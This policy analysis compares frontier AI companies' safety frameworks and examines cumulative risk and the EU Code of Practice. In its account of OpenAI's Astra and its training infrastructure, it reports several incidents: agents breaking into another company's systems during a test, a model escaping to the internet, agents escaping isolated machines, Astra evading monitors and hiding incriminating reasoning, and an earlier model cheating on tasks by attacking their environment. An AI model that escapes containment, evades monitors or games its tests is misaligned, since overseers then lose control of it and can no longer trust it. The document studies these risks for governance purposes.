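The framework also sets no period over which the remaining risk must stay low. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year, but not the accumulated risk. The advisory group would be well placed to estimate the total risk because it sees the reports on every covered deployment, and the board committee has the power to request such an estimate.

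OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which uses the EU's term "systemic risk" and sets risk tiers for four dangers, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had left out of the Preparedness Framework. It contains a separate procedure for accepting systemic risk, so OpenAI now has two ways to decide that a risk is acceptable.

### How GPT-6 Astra passed

OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capabilities in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing.

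OpenAI was already dealing with a July incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test. Astra was not involved. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and moved work on Astra into better-isolated environments. A significant number of tasks stayed on hold until they met the new security requirements, but other training and testing of Astra continued. OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August.

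Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared the model Critical. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

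In the same announcement, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking tasks that they could cheat on by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI added monitors that can stop suspicious activity and initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

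These are real improvements, but they do not show how much risk remains. The model itself let through 8.5% of the test requests. Other safeguards might have caught most of them, and OpenAI had improved its ability to spot abuse spread over several conversations. But in that announcement and its launch summary, OpenAI did not estimate how many attackers would get past all the layers, or how likely one of them was to cause severe harm. Much of the favourable evidence also compares Astra with Sol. Astra could behave better than Sol and still be more dangerous, because its failures could do more damage.

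However, OpenAI also reported in *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release on 3 September, that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI relies on similar monitoring inside the company and in its products, so this weakness could affect many uses of the model at once.

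The decision also fits poorly with the framework, which OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update before any of its models reached the Critical level. OpenAI does not appear to have done so, since the link to the Preparedness Framework in its *Path to Astra* leads to the announcement of the 2025 version.

The commitment to halt development is harder to assess. OpenAI could argue that it never had to stop completely, because it did not firmly classify Astra as Critical until 1 September. By then it had specified the required protections, which had to prevent attackers from misusing the model and contain the model if it acted without authorisation. But OpenAI first made this standard public in the post announcing that Astra met it, so outsiders could not treat it as a limit set in advance.

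OpenAI updated the model's system card several times after the launch. On 29 September, it added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). The underlying model was the same, but an agent that is always running has more opportunities to cause harm than one that answers a question and stops. A judgement about a model's risk therefore needs to account for how much people will use it and in what form.

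### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI announced in August that it would change the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was preparing a new version. On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it had introduced safety cases and a safety review that a model must pass before moving to the next stage. However, it does not appear to have published a replacement for the 2025 version.

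A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in aviation and nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. OpenAI now believes developers should have to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

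Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating, test whether it can escape its isolated environment, keep records it cannot alter, and have a system that automatically pauses the training run if the model does something dangerous. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a model inside the company or by customers.

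The guidelines change what OpenAI judges. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI makes most decisions just before a release, whereas a safety case for training covers a single run, possibly months earlier. OpenAI's later stage reviews add decisions when a model moves from research to internal use and then to public release. These checks should catch problems sooner, and they cover dangers that arise even if OpenAI never releases the model.

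Assessing risk in smaller units, such as individual training runs, produces more decisions that can each look safe on their own, but it does not make the total risk any easier to see. Suppose a company carries out 100 training runs in a year and accepts a 0.1% chance of a serious escape from each. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one escape is about 9.5%.

The runs are not independent, because they share infrastructure. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after one of them exploited a misconfiguration to gain limited internet access, and resumed training on 1 October, as Singh reported for Reuters in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI's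 *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the company's own search, in which its agents found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks.

A safety case that treated each run separately would have to repeat the same assumption about this infrastructure. A single case for the shared environment would be more useful, since it could cover all the runs that depend on that environment and show how many would be exposed if the assumption were wrong. OpenAI already tests the environment as a whole, so it may have much of the evidence for such a case.

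### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds critical capability levels, the levels at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds further protections. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced one for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this would likely result in additional harm on a severe scale. Because the definition refers to "additional" harm, applying it requires a judgement of marginal risk.

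Google DeepMind runs early-warning evaluations with alert thresholds, which are test results that show a model may be getting close to one of these levels. Under an earlier version of the framework, quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council had to review and approve a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels in some areas to help it spot and evaluate other potential risks.

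If a model reaches a critical level, Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before releasing the model. The case has to show in detail how the company has reduced the risks to "manageable levels". In 2025 the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities. The extension is triggered partly by the amount of use, as is OpenAI's rule for internal use of High cyber models. A capability test gives the same result whether a company runs ten copies of a model or a million, but an accident is much more likely with a million.

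In *Frontier safety*, Google DeepMind also commits to detecting dangerous capabilities "throughout the model lifecycle". This could reveal that an older model has become more dangerous, for instance because users have found better ways to combine it with other software. But it would not by itself show how much risk the older model adds to that of its successors.

Google DeepMind says its assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". An explicit decision is better than an implied one because someone has to take responsibility for it and explain it, but the company makes these determinations itself. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the April update an improvement overall, particularly for its tracked capability levels and higher security standard. It also found the new governance section thin and noted that the framework still relied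 on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

In the update, Google DeepMind also merged its risk categories for misalignment and AI research, which may have made it easier to consider related dangers together. A model that can do the company's research can also sabotage it, so the same monitoring failure could matter for both. But combining two risk categories is different from combining the risks of several models.

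### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

Meta defines catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control, and derives its thresholds from those outcomes instead of from capabilities. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) presents the current framework as a more rigorous version of the previous one. In the previous framework, Meta defined its high and moderate levels by how much a model would help someone carry out a particular threat scenario. A model reached the critical level if it would "uniquely enable" such a scenario, and Meta promised to stop development if it could not reduce that model's risk.

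An outcome-based approach would suit cumulative risk because several models can contribute to the same cyberattack. A company could estimate how likely the attack is with all its models available, which would also account for overlap between them. But Meta's published assessments apply the scale to one model at a time.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) describes how Meta applied this procedure. Without safeguards, the model reached the "high risk" threshold in areas other than loss of control. Meta then added several layers of safeguards, tested them, and concluded that they had reduced the risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. It released the model on that basis.

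A few months earlier, in *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), Meta had found the risks of the original Muse Spark acceptable "for release in Meta AI", its assistant. This wording limits the decision to one product, which is sensible because a model that is safe in a closely monitored app may be less safe elsewhere. A new product could therefore need a new decision.

Meta separately assessed a third version, Muse Spark Contemplating, which uses the same foundation but coordinates several agents to work on a problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* puts it at the same risk levels as Muse Spark. Meta evidently recognises that running a model differently can change its risk. Adding the two models' risks together would count many of the same flaws twice, and assessing only one model could miss dangers specific to the other. A joint assessment could separate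 the risks they share from the risks specific to each.

### Why xAI's score limits do not limit risk

xAI comes closest to a numerical acceptance criterion, although its numbers measure test performance. In its August 2025 framework, xAI (2025) promised "quantitative thresholds" for malicious use and loss of control. For the second of these, it would put a system into use if the system had a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK is a benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true when it is under pressure to lie.

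A model could therefore lie in 49% of these tests and pass. A more basic problem is that the score may not measure the danger at all. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. A model that often lies about trivial things might be harmless, while one that almost never lies might still lie when an engineer asks whether it has disabled a safety system.

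Even a more relevant test would not measure how often people use the model or how much harm each failure causes. Suppose a developer requires its model to answer no more than 5% of dangerous questions about weapons, and the model just meets that limit. An attacker who tries 20 versions of a question, each with an independent 5% chance of success, has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The model's score does not reflect these repeated attempts. It would also stay at 5% if the number of attackers doubled or the developer released nine more models with the same score, although the chance of harm may rise in both cases.

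The MASK limit illustrates the method but may no longer apply, because xAI (2025) replaced the framework on 31 December and revised the new one in June 2026. Both versions of the new framework focus on "individual model behaviors", which xAI divides into vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and abilities with both harmless and harmful uses.

An advantage of this structure is that it allows for a single behaviour to contribute to several dangers. xAI points out, for example, that stronger hacking abilities make a rogue AI more likely but hardly affect the risk of bioterrorism. The company could use the same reasoning to trace a flaw shared by several models, but it assesses the behaviours of each model individually. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for instance, reports tests of one model for weapons-related knowledge, hacking and harmful manipulation.

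### Comparing the companies

Many other developers also rely on thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists capability thresholds first among their shared components. The comparison seems to date from late 2025, since it uses Anthropic's old policy, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, and documents that Meta and xAI have since replaced. It is good evidence of how the industry began, but it doesn't establish what the current versions contain.

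The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies on safety. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of six areas. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it used a wider range of tests and worked with a variety of outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI, which fell from fourth to seventh, received a failing grade, as did DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France.

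These differences would make the industry's total risk hard to calculate. "Sufficiently", "manageable" and "moderate" have no common scale, and a benchmark score can't be converted into any of them without a risk model. Careful estimates from the highest-ranked companies would not solve the problem, because much of the uncertainty would come from the developers with the weakest evidence.

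## Clauses that measure a model's risk against competitors' models

AI companies compare their models with one another's even though they lack a common scale. Williams and colleagues read the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six of these (from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to risk relative to competitors' models. Such a comparison could let a company lower its safeguards once a rival had released an equally capable model with weaker ones.

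This kind of reasoning is rare in other industries. European transport regulation has a comparative rule that works in the opposite direction, requiring a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest parallel they offer is biosecurity, where one more laboratory working with a virus that several others already handle may add little risk. Unlike AI companies, though, those laboratories are strictly regulated.

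### What each clause allows

| Developer | Trigger | Effect | Public disclosure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its safeguards in that area, under several conditions | Must announce the change and share supporting information | In the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI still used in September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Anthropic has a clear lead, or its rivals have better safeguards | Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards, in some cases delaying its models | None in the clause itself | In force since February 2026 |
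| Google DeepMind | Other public models are about as capable and less secure | Google DeepMind may lower its recommended security level | None in the clause | From version 3.0, which version 3.1 replaced in April 2026 |
| Meta | The threat scenario could occur without Meta's model | The model does not count as critical | None in the definition | From the February 2025 framework, which Meta replaced in April 2026 |

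OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must "rigorously confirm" that a rival has created the danger and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the provision drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it. OpenAI's announcement described the trigger as a rival's release, but the clause also covers systems that a rival has developed and not released. OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm anything about those.

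The clause appears to still be in force. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, it did not mention any change to the clause. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with the law, has no equivalent clause, but OpenAI says there that it will also keep using the Preparedness Framework.

Anthropic once had a similar clause. Its first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 it widened the clause. If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, on the grounds that this would add only a small amount of risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level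 of risk and urge the US government to act. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic also promised to stay more cautious than the other developer.

The 2026 rewrite dropped that permission. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead lists three situations in which a comparison with rivals obliges the company to do more. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated AI research:

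- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It must delay its work until it can do so or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it must match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, again delaying if necessary.
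- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic must make a significant effort to match it, but need not delay anything.

These commitments do not cover the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In such a race, the company could go ahead partly because its marginal risk was low, provided it followed its rules on disclosing such reasoning in Risk Reports. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations outside the appendix, but does not promise to.

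Uncertainty about how well a rival has protected a model also has opposite effects at the two companies. It prevents OpenAI from confirming the trigger, so OpenAI's safeguards should stay as they are, but it means that the two Anthropic commitments that could force a delay do not apply. Anthropic expects to lack the necessary information in many cases and to rely on its best judgement.

Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It removed this line in September but kept a narrower provision on security against theft of a model's files. This makes some sense, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. The EU Code of Practice has a similar security exemption, tied to open-weight models. Google DeepMind's wording is broader, since "publicly available"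 could include a model that people can use only through a company's website. In that case, stealing an equivalent model's files would still be worthwhile, because the thief could remove its safeguards.

The September version also changed the comparison. The earlier text, as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, referred to widely available models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". The only criterion in the later text is whether the other models have weaker security.

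Meta built the comparison into its definition of a critical model, which must "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Suppose two companies each release a model that could guide the same attack. If either model were unavailable, the attack could still happen with the other, so neither would be critical, even if the attack had been impossible before the two releases. Meta would also have no adjustment to announce, because it makes the comparison before it classifies the model.

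Courts have dealt with this problem before. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the same cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some legal systems hold all of them liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims. Such a claim may be especially strong against a company that recognised a risk, put safeguards in place and then weakened them because a competitor had weakened its own.

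Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison less directly. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models. Amazon considers whether a model provides help beyond public research and existing tools, and those tools might include other companies' models.

### The case for comparing with rivals

The argument for these clauses is strongest in cases of deliberate misuse. Suppose 100 people want help with a cyberattack, and a rival's unprotected model is as useful to them as OpenAI's. If 90 of them would switch to the rival's model, strict safeguards at OpenAI would keep only ten from getting help. The same safeguards might turn away many security researchers with legitimate requests. OpenAI might reasonably conclude that the safeguards no longer prevented enough misuse to justify refusing the researchers.

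Those costs can be considerable. In its August 2026 post, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. It also reported that its stronger security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A company that accepts such costs and delays alone may fall behind a less careful competitor, which is why Anthropic no longer promises to pause regardless of what others do. The Frontier Model Forum similarly argues against fixed standards, which it thinks developers may be unable to sustain without industry-wide or international rules. However, Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that strict standards can prepare a company for later regulation.

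The argument is much weaker for loss of control, where the risks from two models may add up. It fails for accidents that become more common as more people use a model, such as harmful medical advice. Relaxing safeguards on a popular model exposes users who would never have tried the rival's model to a danger they would otherwise have avoided.

Even for misuse, a developer has to establish that the rival's model has crossed the relevant threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave the total risk about the same. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how to do any of this. Companies can struggle to judge whether even their own models have crossed a threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections in May 2025 while it was still determining whether the model needed them. For a competitor's model,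 a company may have to rely on published test results, which can be incomplete, hard to compare or exaggerated. It may also know little about the model's safeguards, some of which competitors keep secret. Companies have sometimes tested models together, which could help.

The more harmful mistakes are overestimating a rival's capabilities and underestimating its safeguards, because either may lead a company to relax its own safeguards when it should not. Competitive pressure makes both mistakes more tempting. Williams and colleagues conclude that comparison with competitors should not become accepted best practice without much more analysis and public discussion.

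### How twelve small increases triple the risk

None of these clauses gives a figure for an acceptable increase. OpenAI's framework rules out a "meaningful" one, and Anthropic's old policy spoke of a "small" one. Suppose that each new model may carry 10% more risk than the riskiest model already available, and that every developer uses the full allowance. After twelve releases, the newest model carries 1.1^12, or about 3.1 times, the starting level of risk:

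| Release | Increase over the riskiest earlier model | Increase over the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 10% | 114% |
| 12 | 10% | 214% |

Every release passes. At the pace of nine releases a year in the earlier example, the whole process would take 16 months.

The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep", and it depends on the baseline. If the baseline moves with each release, every comparison counts all earlier increases as existing risk. If each model adds 10%, the twelfth developer can truthfully report a 10% increase even though the absolute risk has more than tripled. Chen and Alaga's workshop paper *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (2025), which Williams and colleagues cite, discusses the choice between baselines.

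A developer might notice the problem by comparing its new model with its own previous one. If three companies take turns releasing models, and each model carries 10% more risk than the rival model released just before it, then each company's new model carries 33% more risk than its last. A rule allowing only 10% more risk than the company's own previous model would therefore block a release that passes when compared with the latest rival.

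The newest model's risk is also only part of the total. If the starting model carries a 0.1% chance of catastrophe, the twelfth release carries about 0.31%. If all thirteen models are still in use and their risks are independent, the cumulative risk is about 2.4%, compared with 1.3% if every model had stayed at 0.1%. If instead all the danger comes from one shared cause, and any flaw that makes a safer model fail also makes the riskier ones fail, the total is about 0.31%.

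The rise could be much faster if developers overestimate the risk of competitors' models. If each developer overestimates the risk of the riskiest existing model by 10% and then adds its 10% allowance, the true risk grows by 21% with each release and reaches about 9.8 times the starting level after twelve releases. A developer that compares itself with the riskiest of several rivals is especially likely to overestimate, because the model that looks most dangerous may be the one whose risk it has overestimated the most.

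The rise can also happen all at once. If a developer with no safety framework released a model with five times the starting risk, the next developer could immediately release one with 5.5 times the starting risk. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom", in which the least responsible company sets the standard for everyone. An exemption in one company's framework can also lead other companies to weaken their safeguards. They give the example of Meta, which under its 2025 framework could weigh a model's benefits when deciding how to release it. If Meta chose weaker safeguards as a result, companies that compare themselves with Meta could lower theirs.

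### Which conditions would stop the rise

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival would prevent some of this. Two companies bound by the same promise could not keep lowering their safeguards below each other's, because the one with stronger safeguards would have to keep them stronger. But the promise concerns safeguards, and risk also depends on what the model can do. Suppose a rival's safeguards miss 10% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's miss 9%, but each request that gets through to OpenAI's more capable model is 25% more likely to lead to a successful attack. OpenAI's model would carry 12.5% more risk despite its better safeguards, and OpenAI would have to decide whether an increase of that size was "meaningful".

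The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information for others to check. This would stop a company's standards from falling below its competitors', but the baseline itself could still fall, for example after a reckless release.

A fixed baseline would stop the rise in per-model risk in the example. If every model could carry at most 10% more risk than the starting model, the twelfth release would be no riskier than the first. Cumulative risk would still reach about 1.4% if the models' risks were independent, because the number of models would keep growing.

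The fixed baseline would also have to apply to the risk that remains after safeguards. OpenAI's 2021 baseline for biological weapons, for example, only helps it decide whether a model is rated High. The clause about competitors' models can then change how much protection a High model needs. A company could therefore keep a 2021 baseline for years while the remaining risk rose with every release.

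The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed baseline does not account for changes in the world, including some unrelated to AI. For instance, if laboratory equipment became much cheaper, the same advice from a model might become more dangerous. This is a good reason to update a baseline occasionally. A developer that did so could publish its results against both the old and new baselines, so that the update did not hide earlier increases in risk.

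A cap on absolute risk would work even if a competitor released something far worse. If no model could exceed twice the starting level of risk, the first seven releases would pass and the eighth would fail. Developers could still release any number of models just below that limit, so controlling cumulative risk would require a cap on the total. For example, the total cap might be 1% and the starting model's risk 0.1%. If the risks were independent, the starting model and the next six releases would together carry a risk of about 0.95%. The seventh release would raise the total to about 1.14%, so its developer would have to delay it or make it safer.

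Such a cap needs probabilities that developers rarely estimate. It would also have to bind every developer to avoid Anthropic's objection to acting alone.

Public notice alone would not stop the rise in risk. OpenAI must announce that it has adjusted its safeguards, but the clause does not require it to state the resulting level of risk. If twelve companies each announced a change that did not meaningfully increase risk, readers could not work out the total increase. An announcement might also show attackers which model had become easier to misuse, and it would give other developers evidence they could use to justify relaxing their own safeguards.

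Notices would be more useful if they all compared the remaining risk with its level on the same date. In the example, successive notices would show increases of 10%, 21%, 33% and eventually 214%. Developers could publish these figures without describing the weakened safeguards in detail, and a regulator could see the trend well before the twelfth release.

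## The EU Code of Practice and risk "stemming from the model"

The EU already has a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, that can see several developers' risk assessments. A company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice must give the Office a Model Report on a new frontier model's risks and safeguards when it puts the model on the market. The company can redact from the report only what national security law requires it to.

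The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the binding EU AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns the Act's duties for the most advanced models into ten commitments on safety and security, which the Commission released in July 2025. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X, which belongs to the same group as xAI, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed.

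These commitments almost always require signatories to judge the systemic risks "stemming from the model". Commitment 4 also requires the "overall systemic risk" to be acceptable, but the Code does not define that phrase. Whether the EU already has a rule on cumulative risk depends on how one reads it.

### How signatories accept a risk

Before release, a signatory identifies the model's systemic risks and analyses each one. It must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other large-scale risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the steps.

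To make this decision, the signatory defines risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds, for each of the four risks. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, though the signatory may also use risk estimates. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. On its own, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not meet this condition for cyber risk, because its highest level is Critical, which Astra has already reached. OpenAI would need a higher tier in the separate framework it wrote to comply with the law.

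The signatory must also estimate the probability and severity of each harm, which most company frameworks do not require. But the signatory can express the estimate in words, such as "moderate", and can choose its own tiers as long as it explains why they keep risk acceptable. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing against definitions that it has little power over and can't easily compare. She proposes a public taxonomy of the choices behind safety claims, such as when to stop testing. This would make it easier to compare companies' standards but not to add up their risks.

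A signatory must leave a safety margin when it applies its tiers. For instance, if a tier starts at 60% on a hacking test, the signatory might treat any model that scores above 50% as having reached it. The margin allows for improvements after the test, abilities the test missed, and safeguards that attackers get around. These are all ways of misjudging the model under assessment, so a signatory can follow the rule carefully without leaving any room for the risk from other models.

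The signatory may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it hasn't, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must first fix the problem, for example by adding safeguards, restricting access or recalling the model. This duty, in Measure 4.2, has no exception for a company whose rivals continue with weaker safeguards.

A company could still try to write such an exception into its own acceptance criteria. According to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, at a July 2026 meeting with signatories the AI Office took the position that marginal-risk clauses may apply only in exceptional circumstances, with strict requirements for evidence and procedure.

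### Two readings of "overall systemic risk"

Measure 4.1 requires each systemic risk that the signatory has identified, and the overall systemic risk, to be acceptable. On a narrow reading, the overall risk is the combined risk of every kind from one model. A wider reading also includes the risk from the signatory's other models, or even from other developers' models.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) concerns a different commitment, about who within a company is responsible for managing risk, but its method is useful here. It considers the ordinary meaning of the text first, then the surrounding provisions and related law, and then the purpose of the rule. It also considers proportionality and the principle that a rule should have a practical effect.

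The ordinary meaning favours the narrow reading. Measure 4.1 begins by requiring the signatory to explain how it will decide whether the risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, and judging the overall risk is one part of that explanation. For risk assessment, the glossary defines "model" broadly to cover all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards and those in wide use. A company therefore can't make a risky model look safe by splitting it into versions and judging each separately. But the definition does not cover the model's successors or a rival's products.

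The surrounding provisions are less clear. Under Commitment 1, a signatory's safety framework is meant to keep the risks from "their models" acceptable, which could be read to mean all the models taken together. However, a signatory must review its framework if the risks from "at least one of their models" may have become unacceptable, which suggests that the plural refers to each model separately. The remedies in Commitment 4 also fit the per-model reading, because they involve stopping, restricting or changing the model under assessment.

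The Code's purpose is the best support for the wider reading. In recital (i), signatories agree to interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and to give purpose particular weight because AI develops so fast. Ten models that each pass individually could together cause the kind of large-scale harm the Code exists to prevent. But an appeal to purpose can't supply the rules that a limit on total risk would need. A company can't properly assess a rival's models without access to them, and the Code has no rule about who should hold back if total risk is too high. Proportionality also counts against making one company's release depend on facts it can't find out.

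The narrow reading therefore seems correct, at least for other developers' models. Under that reading, a company must still justify the combined risk from each of its own models, as well as the risk in each area. Suppose a company accepts a risk of up to 0.3% in each of the four areas. A model that only just met all four limits would carry a total risk of about 1.2% if the risks were independent, and the company would have to justify that total. Ziosi and colleagues found that safety frameworks often lack any criterion for the combined risk from even one model, so this requirement is an improvement.

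The case for including a signatory's own other models is stronger, since the company already has the information. The AI Office may be able to require this without rewriting the Code. It could try issuing guidance on the AI Act, which signatories have agreed to follow when interpreting the chapter.

### Provisions that look beyond one model

Several parts of the Code require or encourage a signatory to think about more than the model it is about to release:

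| Provision | What it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.1 | General information about a risk, for example from an analysis of other models on the market | Informs the decision |
| Measure 1.3 | At least once a year, whether the signatory's framework still suits the risks from its models | Informs later decisions |
| Commitment 7 | The option of one Model Report for several closely connected models | Informs the decision; could include a sum but need not |
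| Measure 7.5 | How the model changes the wider risk landscape | Informs the AI Office |
| Measure 7.6 | A new assessment every six months of the signatory's most capable models | Repeats the decision for each model |
| Appendix 1.3.3 | Interactions with other AI models and systems | Informs the decision; may add risk from the interaction |

None of them requires a signatory to add one model's risk to another's.

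Market analysis could lead a signatory to accept a model's risk or to reject it. If the signatory finds that three rival models can already guide an attack, it might conclude that its own model adds little risk, or it might worry that attackers will combine all four. The Code doesn't specify which conclusion to draw. Market analysis is also only one of eight suggested ways to gather information, so a signatory could choose others.

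The yearly framework assessment comes closest to a review of everything a company has released. It covers all the company's models and how the company expects people to use them over the next 12 months. But it concerns the quality of the company's procedures, so a company might correctly conclude that it had assessed each of its ten models well without working out how much risk they pose together.

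The Code deals better with shared causes. A signatory may have to review its framework or update a Model Report after a serious incident or near miss involving a "similar model", including one from another developer. If one company's model escaped from a testing environment, for example, other companies with comparable models might have to check whether their own risk judgements still held. This could reveal a flaw common to several developers that none of them would have found by testing its own models.

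A joint Model Report could also help with risks that share a cause. If three models depended on the same filters, one report could show what would happen to all three if the filters failed. The Code allows signatories to write a joint report only when one model's assessment makes no sense without reference to the others, and it never requires them to write one.

The six-monthly updates apply only to a signatory's most capable models. If a company releases a more capable model every four months, each model might drop out of that group before its first update is due, and the company might never have to send a periodic update. It would still have to reassess an older model if it had good reason to think its original justification no longer held, for example because of a major change in how people used the model. Digital Magazin reports that the AI Office told signatories that data on actual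 use can inform their risk assessments after release. Anthropic's Risk Reports are broader because they cover every public model, old or new.

Measure 7.5 is useful mainly to the AI Office. Signatories must report developments that could affect risk management more widely, such as a model whose written reasoning is harder for people to follow. If several developers reported this in the same year, the office could see that a safeguard many models rely on was weakening.

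Other models can directly increase the risk attributed to a new model only through interactions with it. Suppose the models already in use carry a combined risk of 1%, and a new model would carry 0.2% on its own. But attackers could combine it with an older model, so releasing it would raise the total to 1.5%. The signatory should then count 0.5 percentage points, rather than 0.2, as stemming from the new model. The existing 1% would not factor into the decision.

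### A chain of reference models

Signatories have fewer duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that the Code calls a safe reference model. They don't have to arrange independent outside evaluations, give outside evaluators free access after release, send six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the Model Report. These exemptions make sense for a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model, for example.

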